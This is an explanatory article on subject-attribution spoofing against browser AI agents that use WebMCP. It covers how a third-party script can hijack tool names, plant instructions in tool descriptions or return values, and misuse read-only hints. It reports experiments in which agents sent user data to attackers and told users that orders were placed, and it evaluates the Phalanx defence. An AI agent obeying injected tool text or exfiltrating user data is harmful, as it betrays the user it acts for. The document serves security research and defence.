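# Subject-attribution spoofing in browser-based LLM agents

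## What does it mean for a tool call to be attributed to the wrong subject?

Subject-attribution spoofing is an attack on browser agents, which are language models that read web pages and act on them in a browser, usually while the user is signed in to the sites involved. These agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as `checkout` with a delivery address. The browser, the agent or a web server has to decide which party is behind a tool, an instruction or a request. That party is the subject, and the decision is subject attribution. Spoofing causes the browser, agent or server to identify the wrong party, for example by mistaking a stranger's tool for the shop's or a stranger's instruction for the customer's.

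*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced the term "subject-attribution spoofing" in a study of WebMCP, a draft browser interface through which web pages offer tools to agents. The weakness is older than the term and comes from the way browsers tell websites apart. It matters more once a language model acts in a browser where someone has already signed in.

### A shopper, a shop and an analytics script

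A shopper signs in to an online shop and asks a browser agent to buy the shoes in the basket. The shop's page provides the agent with a tool named `checkout`. The page also loads a script from an analytics company that counts visits and clicks for the shop. The shopper has probably never heard of this company.

When the shopper signed in, the shop's server sent the browser a session cookie, a secret token that the browser attaches to later requests to the shop. The server recognises the token and treats each request as the shopper's. The agent works in the same browser, so its requests carry the cookie too, and it needs no password of its own. The agent can generally do whatever the shopper could do on the site, such as looking up past orders, changing the address or paying with a saved card.

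Browsers separate sites by origin, which is the scheme, host and port in a page's address. The same-origin policy stops scripts on one origin from reading pages on another, so a script on an unrelated website cannot read the shopper's order history. The policy protects much less within a single page, where protection depends largely on how the shop loads the analytics company's code. If the shop embeds the code in an iframe, a page within the page with its own address, the code keeps the analytics company's origin and the browser isolates it from the shop's page. Sites more often load analytics directly as a third-party script, which the browser runs with the shop's origin. The same-origin policy then treats the script as the shop's own code, so the script can read and change the page and send requests to the shop's server with the shopper's cookie.

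The agent adds a loop on top of this. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of it as

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here f is the language model, p is the user's opening request, Trₜ₋₁ is the trajectory (every earlier action and its resulting observation), and Mₜ is memory that persists between tasks. The model produces an action aₜ, which may be a tool call or a message to the user. The environment changes and returns an observation, then the agent adds the action and observation to the trajectory and repeats the loop.

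That formula has a separate slot for the user's opening request but not for the user's later answers. If the agent asks the shopper which size to order, the reply enters the trajectory as an observation, as product pages and tool results do. The model can identify where a piece of text came from only if that information arrives with the text.

### What WebMCP is for, and where it stands

Without help from the site, an agent has to infer from the page's structure or appearance which box takes the postcode and which button submits the payment. WebMCP lets the site declare this. A page registers a tool by supplying a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for the inputs and a function to run. InfoQ (2026) describes these tools as a menu of named, typed actions. Developers can write them in JavaScript or add a few attributes to an existing HTML form.

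WebMCP takes its name from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's protocol for connecting language models to outside tools. An early text of the specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, compares a page that uses the interface to an MCP server whose tools run in the page rather than on a backend. It also allows a "browser's agent" to be part of the browser or to come from an extension.

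The shop's code registers `checkout`, and the browser adds it to the page's tool registry. The agent gets the list of tools, compares their names and descriptions with the shopper's request, picks `checkout` and fills in the arguments. The browser then runs the registered function inside the page, and the function's output goes back to the agent as an observation. Whoever wrote the function therefore receives the arguments and controls the output.

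WebMCP remained a proposal in the autumn of 2026. On 9 June, Chrome for Developers (2026) announced an origin trial beginning with Chrome 149. An origin trial lets sites try an experimental feature with real visitors for a limited time and report back. On Chromestatus, its feature tracker, the Chrome team estimated that the trial would run through version 156 and that the feature would ship in 157. On its general WebMCP page, revised on 7 October, Chrome for Developers (2026) still described WebMCP as a proposed standard, subject to change, and invited sites to join the trial.

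Other browser makers have shown less support. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext*, a page in a catalogue of web features, lists Safari as opposed, with privacy and security among the stated concerns, and Firefox's position as unknown. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which hosts the group drafting the specification, still had its architecture, privacy and security reviews open on 20 August, according to the minutes of its *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026).

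The interface has also moved from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext`. W3C TAG's *Question* (2026) records that the consortium's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) recommended the change in May because the `navigator` object represents the browser, whereas the set of tools belongs to one loaded document. Mozilla's *Sync PR 61186*, a record of changes to the browsers' shared tests, shows Chromium dropping the old form. For attribution, the move is a reminder that a WebMCP tool belongs to a document, and the interface does not associate it with any one script within that document.

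### The narrow sense of the term

Lee and colleagues had that gap in mind when they listed subject-attribution spoofing beside two other risks: tools that outlive the page view they were made for, and instructions planted in tool text. They describe the spoofing more than they define it, saying that the tool list doesn't record origin, so any script on the page can claim a tool's name, remove another script's tool or replace it with its own. Their attacker is a compromised advertising or analytics script that the site has loaded. In the shop example, the analytics script could register its own payment tool, and the agent could not tell that the shop didn't write it.

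The phrase "no origin" now needs a qualification. Lee and colleagues tested an implementation of the draft of 17 June 2026. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), documentation revised in October, shows a tool list in which each entry has an `origin` field and a reference to the tool's window. Lee and colleagues' complaint is therefore no longer literally true of the current interface, but its substance still holds because the field contains the origin of the page. A tool from the shop's own code and a tool from the analytics script would both appear under the shop's address. The field helps an agent distinguish the shop's page from another company's embedded frame, but not between two scripts on the same page.

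The standards group has worked mostly on that boundary between origins. At W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) of 16 April, the discussion of how to protect tools from third-party scripts was largely about iframes. The group resolved that a page should be able to list, when it registers a tool, which other origins may see it. Klepper and Beaufort document that tools are now invisible to other origins by default, and that an iframe from another origin cannot register any unless the embedding page allows it. These rules would do much to restrict the shop's analytics if they ran in an iframe, but they do not restrict an ordinary script loaded directly into the page.

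### Three attributions that can fail

Subject-attribution spoofing gets a tool call credited to the wrong party. One way is to pose as the tool's provider, but here the term also covers cases where the agent or the site mistakes who gave an instruction, or the server mistakes who is calling. The shop example shows how these errors can occur separately.

The browser and the agent have to identify who provides each tool. For `checkout`, the correct provider is the shop. If the analytics script has registered a tool under a plausible name and the agent mistakes it for the shop's, the agent responds to the shopper's genuine request by sending their address, and anything else the input schema includes, to the analytics company's code.

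The agent, and sometimes the page, must determine who gave an instruction or approval. Suppose a customer review on a shoe shop's page tells agents to add a gift card to the order, and the agent does so. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. It is also an attribution error if the agent acts as though the shopper had made the request. Approval can be misattributed too, for example when a script presses a confirmation button and the page records the shopper's consent. The tool may be working correctly in both cases, since the shop's real `checkout` processes forged and genuine orders alike.

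The shop's backend has to determine who is calling it, and it has little information to use. The shopper's own click, the agent's tool call and a background request from the analytics script can all arrive from one browser with one cookie, and the server records the shopper as the caller each time. At the August meeting of the standards group, Yoav Weiss said that developers want to know which agents their visitors use, and suggested something like the user-agent string, the short text that identifies a browser's make and version. He wanted it for measuring performance rather than for security, and the group did not settle the matter. A server could not verify an agent's label for itself from the label alone.

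Each of these failures can occur without the others. In the gift-card case, the server identifies the right customer and the agent uses the right tool, but the order didn't come from the shopper. With the analytics company's false payment tool, the instruction is legitimate but the provider is wrong. A script can also quietly send its own request to the shop without using an agent. Fixing one failure may therefore leave the others in place, so anyone who claims to have "solved" spoofing needs to specify which decision the fix corrects.

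The extent of WebMCP's responsibility for this is disputed. Dominic Farolino of Google, one of the proposal's main contacts, told the TAG in August 2026 that most of the security worries concern agents on the web in general. He argued that an agent filling in a normal HTML form can also mix up data from different sites or enter personal details in the wrong place, and that no JavaScript interface can prevent this. Matthew Atkinson replied in the same discussion, recorded in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), that building WebMCP into browsers makes agents part of the platform, and that a new feature should improve on the risks people already face.

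Farolino seems right about instructions and callers, since a planted review or a shared cookie causes the same problem with or without a tool registry. His case is weaker on providers. Although a hostile script could always draw a false checkout button, WebMCP has the agent choose tools from a list by name and description, which adds a new point at which somebody has to know who wrote each entry.

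Some deceptions fall outside even the wider sense. The shop might register a tool called `save_for_later` that places an order. The agent would be right about the provider and the shopper's request but wrong about what the tool does. WebKit, the team behind Safari's engine, raised this problem in its objection to WebMCP. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the team citing the specification's own statement that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." Knowing who wrote the tool would not prevent this kind of misdescription, though it would help in deciding whom to blame.

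### Authentication, authorisation and attribution

The login in the example worked, but attribution failed. Authentication establishes that a party is who it claims to be, and the shop did that when it accepted the shopper's password. Authorisation determines what that party may do, and the shopper was allowed to buy both shoes and gift cards. Attribution connects a particular act to a party, and the shop got this wrong when it treated the gift card order as the shopper's, because the shopper did not place it.

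Siu and colleagues make the same distinctions in their formal model. They divide all information sources into currently authenticated ones, such as the signed-in user, and unauthenticated ones, such as web pages. In their permission graph G = (S, R), S is the set of sources, and a pair (s₁, s₂) in R means that s₁ may access or influence s₂. For attribution, they define one function that identifies which inputs contained the instructions that led to an action, and another that traces where those inputs came from.

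They call these functions oracles because they specify what a defence would need to know, whether or not anyone can compute it. The first looks especially hard to compute, because a language model's action can't be traced directly to the sentence that prompted it, so a defender has to infer the connection. Tracing where an input came from is closer to record-keeping, as long as the systems that handle the input record its source.

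Source authorisation is a security property that requires an agent to take commands only from authenticated sources. Spoofing gets around this requirement by making a command appear to come from an authenticated source. If the tracing step has attributed a reviewer's sentence to the shopper, the command passes the check because the shopper is an authenticated user. More passwords would not help, and stricter permissions for gift cards would help only if they also hindered customers who want one.

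These errors also tend to last. Siu and colleagues judge each action against an execution context, which consists of the request, the trajectory, the memory, the state of the environment, the authenticated sources and the permission graph. A violation at one step corrupts the context for later steps. If the false payment tool reports that the shop requires a new delivery address, that statement enters the trajectory as the shop's, and the agent may act on it several pages later.

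### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Norm Hardy described one in a short 1988 article, "The Confused Deputy." The deputy was a compiler with permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no right to change those records gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the destination for its debugging output, and the compiler used its own authority to overwrite the records.

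Siu and colleagues (2026) formalise the case as a mismatch of rights. An agent a accesses a resource r on the command of a user u, and the agent has a right to the resource but the user does not. In the notation of their permission graph, (u, r) ∉ R while (a, r) ∈ R.

For example, the shop might run its own customer-service agent with access to every order. A signed-in shopper asks the agent for another customer's address, and the agent looks it up. No one has forged anything, and the agent correctly identifies the shopper as the person who gave the command. Its mistake is relying on its own permission instead of checking the shopper's.

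In spoofing, the error is in identifying who gave the command. In the gift-card order, the person the agent believes it is serving has the right to buy, so the pair (u, r) is in R and a permission check on u succeeds, even though u is the wrong person to check. The two failures therefore need different remedies. Checking the commander's rights before each action fixes the customer-service agent but doesn't stop a command attributed to the wrong person. A perfect record of who asked for what would expose the planted review, but it wouldn't fix the customer-service agent unless someone also compared the name with the permissions.

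People often use "confused deputy" more loosely, for any program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of a party that has none. In this sense, the shopper's browser agent is a confused deputy once it gives an address to the analytics company's tool, and spoofing is one way to cause the confusion. This usage is acceptable and closer to how most engineers talk, but it doesn't distinguish a deputy that identified the requester correctly and failed to check its rights from one that would have checked the rights of the wrong party.

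## How can one script on a page pass its tool off as the site's own?

Any script that runs with a page's origin can write to that page's tool registry, so the analytics script in the shop example doesn't need to break into anything. It calls `registerTool`, just as the shop's own code does, and the browser adds the same kind of entry. The script's options depend on whether it acts during registration, listing, selection, execution or removal.

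### Registration

The Web Machine Learning Community Group's April 2026 draft defines the registry as a map from tool names to tool definitions. A definition contains the tool's name, description, input schema and function. It can also include a display title and a read-only hint, which is the author's own claim that the tool changes nothing. It has no field identifying the script that supplied it. If a script tries to register a tool under a name already in the map, the browser throws an error and rejects the new tool.

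The current design improves on an early one from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, which included a function called `provideContext`. That function cleared all existing tools before adding new ones, so any script could have removed the shop's tools with one call. The standards group dropped it on 5 March 2026 after a participant pointed out that it let scripts overwrite earlier tools, according to minutes published by W3C.

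Refusing duplicate names stops one script from overwriting another's tool, but it also gives each name to whichever script registers it first. If the analytics script runs before the shop's code and registers `checkout`, the shop's own registration fails. Analytics code often loads early to count visitors who leave quickly.

Scripts can already claim the same tool name by accident. TYPO3, a content-management system with WebMCP support, tells site owners that a tool may be missing because a chatbot or consent widget took its name first. TYPO3 then skips the tool and prints a warning in the browser's developer console, where shoppers and agents are unlikely to look. Tools made from HTML forms follow a similar rule. A browser test on Searchfox, a site for searching browser source code, adds two forms with the same tool name and checks that only one tool appears, with no second notice that the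 tool list has changed.

### Listing and selection

The agent next asks for the list of tools. According to Klepper and Beaufort's documentation of Chrome's current interface, `getTools` returns the tools in alphabetical order, so the agent can't tell from a tool's position who registered it or when. The origin field shows the shop's address for both the shop's tools and the analytics company's.

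Page scripts can call `getTools` too, so the analytics script can read the names, descriptions and input schemas of the shop's tools and copy them, including those of the real `checkout` if it is listed. It can also listen for the `toolchange` event to learn when the shop registers another tool.

The model then compares the shopper's request with the text of each entry. If the analytics script has taken the name `checkout`, its tool is the only one of that name in the list, so the model has no other `checkout` to compare it with. The script can instead leave the real `checkout` alone and add a tool with a different name, such as `verify_address`, whose description includes an instruction to call it before every purchase. The model then has to judge whether this extra step is part of the task.

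People working on the draft anticipated this. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, November 2025), a set of slides from Microsoft, listed instructions hidden in tool names and descriptions as a route for prompt injection. At the standards group's meeting on 19 March 2026, Johann Hofmann argued against letting embedded frames register tools, giving the hypothetical example of an advertiser registering a tool with the claim "this is the real checkout tool" (W3C minutes). The same trick is easier for a script in the main page, which needs no permission from the page to register a tool.

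A tool's author also writes its safety annotations. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to set the read-only hint on tools that don't change state, which helps agents decide when to ask the user for confirmation, and to set a "consequential" hint on tools that spend money or whose actions can't be undone. If the analytics script copies `checkout` but replaces the consequential hint with the read-only one, the agent may skip the confirmation prompt. Even if the prompt appeared, it could correctly identify the site as the shop's.

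### Execution and removal

If the agent picks the false `checkout`, it fills in the delivery address, and the browser passes the arguments to the analytics company's function after checking their shape, which is all it can check here. In March the standards group resolved that browsers should validate inputs and outputs against a tool's schema, but the attacker wrote this schema, so the arguments will satisfy it.

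The function sends the address to the analytics company's server and returns a message such as "Order placed". The agent adds the message to its trajectory and tells the shopper that the shoes are on their way. Its log would show a successful call to `checkout` at the shop's web address. The shop never received the order, and the analytics company doesn't appear in the log.

Any script on the page can already read it and send requests with the shopper's cookie, without using the agent. But the agent may have information that the page doesn't. Huang assumes in his slides that agents can receive personal details, browsing history and payment information, and can draw on context from several websites. He compares a tool that takes a dress size and a price with one that also takes age, pregnancy and location, which an agent trying to be helpful might fill in from what it knows about the user.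 Huang was concerned about shops asking for too much, but a script posing as the shop can write the same schema. It can also influence the agent's later steps through the message it returns, which the agent will treat as the shop's.

A script can also exploit the way tools are removed. On 19 March the group recorded its agreement that nobody should be able to remove a tool that somebody else registered. The draft then tied removal to an abort signal, a standard JavaScript device for cancelling things. The site creates a controller and passes the controller's signal along when it registers the tool. Firing the controller later removes the tool, no matter who fires it.

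The controller is an ordinary object in the page, though, so if a site keeps it in a variable that other scripts can read, those scripts can remove the site's tool. A script that runs early enough can also replace `registerTool` with a wrapper that passes each registration on to the browser with a signal the attacker controls. Either way, the analytics script can remove the shop's `checkout` and register its own tool under that name. An attacker might prefer this to taking the name first, because the shop's registration succeeds and its developers see no error.

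### The Mid-Session Tool Injection experiments

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested these attacks in June. Their paper, *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, calls them Mid-Session Tool Injection, which means changing the tools an agent sees during a session. It divides them into "tool hijacking", which changes which tools exist, and "tool framing", which changes what the agent understands a tool to be for. The attacker was again a compromised third-party script in the victim's page.

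They gave the agents four jobs, each with a fixed sequence of legitimate tools:

- find articles on AI safety and save the most relevant one to a knowledge base;
- fetch a week's sales data, write a report and email it to management;
- inspect a shopping cart, apply a coupon and check out;
- check the version of a graphics driver, download the latest one and install it.

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server. In this testbed the tool sent its data as soon as the agent called it, so the success rate in effect measures how often the agent called it. They separately recorded whether the agent finished the user's job. They mention 40 runs for Claude under one attack, and the other percentages in the main results are consistent with 40 runs.

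| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool and replace it | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Register the name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Misleading description, padded to 1,203 words | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Combined attack | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

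The setting was partly simulated. The page ran in a real browser, but a JavaScript library stood in for the browser's built-in WebMCP code, and the agent ran in a separate Node.js program that called the models through their makers' APIs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Chrome's built-in version might behave differently. No real shopper was watching, either. The WebMCP draft was also unsettled. According to W3C, its security and privacy section was blank in April, when the group was just beginning to model threats. The group decided to seek a wide security and privacy review on 25 June, about three weeks after the date on the study (W3C, 2026).

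The first two rows still demonstrate the logic persuasively. If a registry holds one tool per name and doesn't record its author, a model looking for `checkout` will call the only `checkout` there is. The exact percentages for the misleading descriptions are less reliable outside these four jobs, since they depend on how a particular model responds to a particular sentence.

### Why the quieter attack fails more often

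In hijacking, the malicious tool has the same name as the legitimate one. The job already requires a call to that name, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to make it, and the model has little reason to be suspicious. With a misleading description, the attacker leaves the legitimate tools in place and adds one that the job doesn't need. The attacker then has to persuade the model through the description to make an extra call, and Claude declined more often than it agreed.

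The same difference explains why the agent usually still completes the user's task. An agent that calls a fake logging tool before `send_email` can still call the real `send_email`, so the manager gets the report. An 81% completion rate probably looks normal, since agents facing no attack completed 61 of 80 tasks, or about 76%, in Lee and colleagues' August study of browser defences.

The hijacked runs mostly stalled at the first step because of how the experimenters built their malicious tool. They note that a better-prepared attacker could return the success message the agent expects, and the agent would carry on. An attacker therefore doesn't have to choose between certainty and stealth. In the shop, a script that kept a reference to the real function could even pass the order on after copying the address, and the shoes would still arrive. Nobody has measured that version, but it would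 combine the near-certain success in the first two rows with completion rates much closer to those in the rows below.

The padded description used a different disguise, putting the malicious instruction in roughly the first 40 words and following it with compliance language about security standards and data-protection law. Compared with the short version, Gemini called the padded tool more often and GPT-5.4 less than half as often, while Claude never called it. Chrome advises sites to keep descriptions under 500 characters, and an agent that rejected longer ones would block this attack. An agent that cut them off at 500 characters might well keep the malicious instruction, since it comes first. At least for tool responses, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that agent builders reject any that are too long.

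The combined attack is harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues describe it in one place as a misleading description plus a read-only hint, and in another as a description plus taking or replacing a tool's name. The 85% completion rate suggests that the attack worked mainly by persuasion, and the attack did hardly better than the misleading description alone.

The attack's success also depends on the job. In the August study, which again used misleading descriptions, undefended agents fell for the attack in all 20 runs of the checkout job but in only 10 of 20 runs of the driver update. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a malicious payment tool can plausibly stand in for `checkout`, whereas checking, downloading and installing a driver leave no obvious place for a substitute.

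### When the script has to act

Lee and colleagues also varied the moment of replacement. When the script swapped the tool before the agent started, the attack succeeded in 100% of runs. It succeeded in none when the swap came at any of three later points:

- after the agent had fetched the tool list but before the model's first decision;
- after the model had chosen a tool but before the call went out;
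- after the first call.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the attacker must replace the tool before its first use, but two of the three failures also came before the first use. The swap apparently has to happen before the agent reads the tool list. Yet the 94% in the main experiment came from a tool that the script replaced during the task, after a trigger condition was met. The paper notes that the main runs differ from the earliest timing point, but it doesn't explain why a swap during the task worked in the main experiment and failed in the timing test. Perhaps the agent fetched a fresh list after the trigger.

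If so, the three zeros are less reassuring, because they would reflect an agent working from an old copy of the list. Chrome's `toolchange` event exists so that software can keep its copy up to date. An agent that refreshes after every change would promptly pick up new tools from both the shop and the attacker. The result also depends on what the browser does when an agent calls a tool that has disappeared since the agent listed it. If the browser looks up the name again, it will find the replacement, but if it accepts only the original registration, the call fails and the address isn't sent.

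Misleading descriptions became gradually less effective the later the script added the tool. They succeeded in 82% of runs when the script added it before any sensitive data had entered the conversation, in 62% when it did so afterward, and in 28% when it did so immediately before the final action. A script that loads with the page would normally add its tool at the earliest of these points.

### Would a better model notice?

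Lee and colleagues repeated most of the attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Registering the name first succeeded every time with both these older models and the newer ones. Replacement succeeded 100% of the time with the older models and 94% with the newer ones. The drop comes entirely from Gemini, which had no older counterpart in the comparison, while GPT and Claude stayed at 100%.

On misleading descriptions, the average fell from 74% to 59%. Claude dropped from 75% to 38%, while GPT rose slightly from 72% to 78%. Newer models may be becoming less susceptible to pushy tool descriptions, but GPT's results show no such improvement.

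All three of the newer models have since been superseded. Their successors may well do better on the descriptions, but it is hard to see how they could do better on the registry. Even a more capable model cannot tell who wrote the function from a list that shows one `checkout`, the shop's origin and a sensible description. It might become suspicious if the result looks odd, but by then it has already sent the address. The remedies that Lee and colleagues later tried, including a credential that ties each tool to its registrant, therefore work outside the model.

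### Does the read-only hint fool agents?

In the study's field ablation, which varied one part of the tool definition at a time, a malicious tool with only the read-only hint set succeeded in 87% of runs. The full table of attacks, however, lists a 6% success rate for the variant with only that hint. Both figures are averages over the same three models.

The trials in the ablation and the full table differed in more than the hint. The ablation used one fixed job and a tool named `audit_logger`. The full table averages over all four jobs, and Lee and colleagues give `report_auditor` as an example of the tool's name, with a description that presents it as a read-only check of data integrity.

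Averaging over four jobs can't explain the gap. If each job had the same number of runs, an average of 6% means the rate in any single job was at most 24%. Averaging also can't explain Gemini's results, because it called the tool in 100% of the ablation runs but in none of the runs behind the full table, for any job.

The tool's name probably explains part of its success. The ablation's baseline tool, called `diagnostic_probe`, had neutral text and no hint, and its success rate was 0%. Going from that baseline to 87% therefore involved changing both the name and the hint. In Lee and colleagues' August study, success still varied with the name when a filter removed the descriptions, from 0% for irrelevant or generic names to 25% for names that sounded like a common step, 55% for names from the task's own field and 70% for names that sounded essential. In the June study, a variant that relied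 mainly on a plausible business name averaged 39%, though its sample description also contained a mild warning about skipping the step.

Still, `audit_logger` and `report_auditor` sound fairly similar, and `audit_logger` doesn't always work. It is also the example name for a variant whose description claimed that company policy required the call. That variant worked 17% of the time on average, and never on Claude.

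In another ablation trial, Lee and colleagues kept the name `audit_logger`, left out the hint and added persuasive text to the input schema. GPT-5.4 never called the tool. The schema text doesn't seem to have discouraged it, because adding the same kind of text to a misleading description left its rate at 100%. So the name alone was probably not enough for GPT-5.4, and the hint may explain its 60% rate in the hint-only trial. The same reasoning doesn't work for Claude, whose rate fell from 100% to 0% when schema text was added to the misleading description, or for Gemini, which called the tool every time with the schema text alone.

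These trials are too small to support strong conclusions. Every figure in the ablation is a multiple of 20%, which is what five runs per model would produce, so 60% would mean three runs out of five. The hint may well make an agent more likely to call a tool whose name already suits the job, but 87% is not a fair estimate of the hint's effect alone. To isolate that effect, the trials would also need to test `audit_logger` in the same job with neutral text and no hint.

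## Does binding each tool to whoever registered it stop the spoofing?

Binding a tool to its registrant stops other scripts from removing or replacing it, but it doesn't reveal who the registrant is. If the analytics script registers `checkout` before the shop does, the analytics script keeps it. Lee and colleagues reached both conclusions in August with WebMCP-Phalanx, a prototype that combines extra record-keeping in the browser with a second agent that reads suspicious text. Most of the prototype's success against malicious instructions came from the second agent.

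### From registration to tool call

Suppose the shop's code registers `checkout` in a browser with Phalanx built in. The browser stores the registry internally, where page scripts can't edit it directly. After accepting the tool, the browser gives the script that registered it a new capability credential, an unforgeable handle for that tool. Any script must present the same handle to overwrite or remove `checkout` later.

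When the agent requests the tool list, the browser uses its own records to tag each tool with its origin, so a script can't forge the tag. But the tag, like the `origin` field in Chrome's current interface, doesn't distinguish between scripts on the same page.

Phalanx also removes some tools when the shopper moves to another page. Many shops are single-page applications, whose code redraws the page between basket and payment without loading a new document. Under the draft, a tool survives such a change and disappears only on a full reload. Phalanx requires each tool to declare whether it should last for the whole session or only until the next navigation. It detects page changes through the History API, which these sites use to update the address bar, and then removes the short-lived tools. But the tool's author chooses the lifespan, so a malicious script could declare that its tool should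 last for the whole session.

While a tool runs, the browser monitors outgoing requests and changes to the page, and compares them with the tool's declared behaviour. If a tool declared as read-only sends a request, the browser downgrades the tool and passes the new label to the agent along with the tool's output. The request has already been sent by then, and Lee and colleagues accept that this part of the design detects a first violation but doesn't prevent it. It also detects only behaviour that contradicts the tool's declaration. A false `checkout` that never claimed to be read-only could presumably send the shopper's address elsewhere without raising an alarm, since the real one has to send the address too.

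The monitor can misattribute changes to the page. When a tool runs asynchronously, other code can run before it finishes, and the monitor may not be able to tell which tool made a change. A hostile script could conceivably exploit this by altering the page while the shop's tool is running, so that the monitor attributes the change to the shop's tool.

The browser combines these signals into one trust label per tool:

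| Label | When the browser assigns it | What happens to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The tool has a valid credential and has behaved as declared | The main agent may use it directly |
| Yellow | The tool has a valid credential but declares that it changes its surroundings | Its text gets a light check first |
| Red | The tool has no legitimate origin, or its behaviour contradicted its declaration | The system quarantines or blocks it |

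Two agents act on the labels. The privileged agent can call tools. The quarantine agent reads suspicious text but can't call anything, so it can't follow an instruction in a tool's description to send an address to some server. It checks a tool's description and input schema at registration, and later checks the tool's output before the privileged agent sees it. Earlier two-agent designs relied on untrusted text already being identified, and Lee and colleagues intended the browser's labels to identify it.

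As a last resort, the browser would ask the user to confirm an action through a channel that the page can't imitate. To avoid tiring users with prompts, it would do this only for red tools. Lee and colleagues did not test this channel. It would also come too late for the shopper in the running example, because the analytics company's tool starts with a valid credential and would turn red only after the browser caught it misbehaving.

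### What the credential prevents

In the ownership tests, scripts tried to overwrite or remove a legitimate tool. They succeeded in all 20 runs when no credential protected the tool and in none of 20 when one did, with each failed attempt returning an error. In another test, the legitimate tool answered the agent in none of 20 runs before the change and in all 20 after it. Every attempt by Lee and colleagues to forge a credential also failed.

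Ordinary code checks the handle, so a call without the right one should fail every time. Twenty runs would be a small sample if a language model made the decision, but here repeating the same attack would teach little. It would be more useful to test a new way of obtaining the handle.

WebMCP already provides part of this protection through its ban on duplicate tool names and its abort signals. An abort controller that no other script can reach works much like a credential, because only its holder can remove the tool.

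The standards group had also considered a design closer to Phalanx. At its March meeting on tool removal, Dominic Farolino presented three designs, one of which had `registerTool` return a token for removing the tool later. His only reservation was that no existing web interface worked that way. According to W3C, the group chose to have scripts remove a tool by passing its definition back to the browser. The draft later replaced that with abort signals.

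The browser creates the Phalanx credential, which gives it an advantage over abort signals. A script that wraps `registerTool` early enough can pass in its own abort signal, but it can't choose the credential. It could still keep a copy of the credential that the browser returns to the shop, so Phalanx also needs a version of `registerTool` that page scripts can't replace.

The prototype could only imitate this condition, using a JavaScript library in place of native browser support. The library loaded before the attacker's code and kept clean copies of the built-in functions it relied on. Lee and colleagues consider their results conservative because a real browser would have more power over page scripts than a library has. That seems right for overwriting and removal, as long as browser makers agree to lock the interface. A locked function would be somewhat unusual, since page scripts can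 wrap most web functions today and monitoring tools routinely do.

Anyone who steals a credential can use it as well as its owner can. Lee and colleagues note that a site also loses its protection if it exposes a function that removes tools on request. Such functions are likely to be common. At the March meeting, participants said that components built with React, a popular JavaScript framework, should be able to remove their tools when they leave the page, and Victor Huang expected frequent removal in shopping flows in particular. If the analytics script can call the shop's own clean-up function, it can remove the shop's tools without the credential, which makes the function a confused deputy.

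### A valid credential for the wrong party

The analytics script can register `verify_address` and receive a credential, just as the shop did for `checkout`. Lee and colleagues say that the credential proves possession, not identity, and that the browser would issue one to a malicious partner's script on the same terms. In their abstract, they make a stronger claim, that each tool is bound to its "registering principal". But the browser binds the tool to whoever holds a handle, and does not distinguish between the shop and the analytics company.

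First-come naming is also still a problem. If the analytics script registers `checkout` before the shop does, the credential helps the attacker, because the shop can't remove the false tool without the handle. The ownership results in August don't apply to this attack.

Still, the credential helps a shop that registers its tools before loading anyone else's code, because a later script can't remove them. Without the credential, the shop would also have to protect its tools from removal for the rest of the visit. Registering first is harder when the shop adds `checkout` only once the shopper opens the basket, because the name is free for another script to take until then.

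At its 25 June meeting, the standards group discussed letting a site declare a page's tools before the page's scripts run, as W3C recorded. The group was thinking about tools that aren't ready yet and tools that should persist from page to page, but an early declaration might also help prevent spoofing by reserving the name `checkout` for the shop. The shop would still need a script to supply the function behind the name. If any script on the page could do that, the analytics script could still spoof the tool by supplying its own function first.

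Reserving names would not stop `verify_address`, because the shop never wanted that name. To stop it, the browser or the agent has to know which script registered the tool and whether the shop trusts that script. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a browser record of script identity and a trust policy that the site declares to WebMCP, but they tested neither.

### Why the labels didn't help by themselves

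A malicious tool with a valid credential can still carry a malicious instruction. To see which part of Phalanx stops these attacks, Lee and colleagues ran them against four levels of defence, with 80 runs for each combination. In one version, the instruction was in the tool's description. In the other, a harmless-looking tool returned text telling the agent to call another tool, which then sent the data away.

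| Defence | Attacks through descriptions | Attacks through return values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Trust labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| A rule that strips out the text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| The quarantine agent reads the text | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels made almost no difference. They did little against malicious descriptions because the browser gives a credential to every tool it successfully registers, so checking for one can't separate the shop's tools from the attacker's. They did little against malicious return values because the browser assigns the label at registration, before the malicious text exists.

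Lee and colleagues suggest that the labels made description attacks slightly more successful by marking the malicious tools as trusted. Chance could easily explain two extra successes in 80 runs, so the data don't establish this. The worry is still reasonable, because an agent that treats a green label as an endorsement has less reason to question a strange instruction.

Lee and colleagues also chose not to block tools that the browser had caught violating their declarations, because they wanted an upper bound on the attacks' success. In practice, a red label might prevent a second leak through the same tool, but it wouldn't recover the address the tool had already sent.

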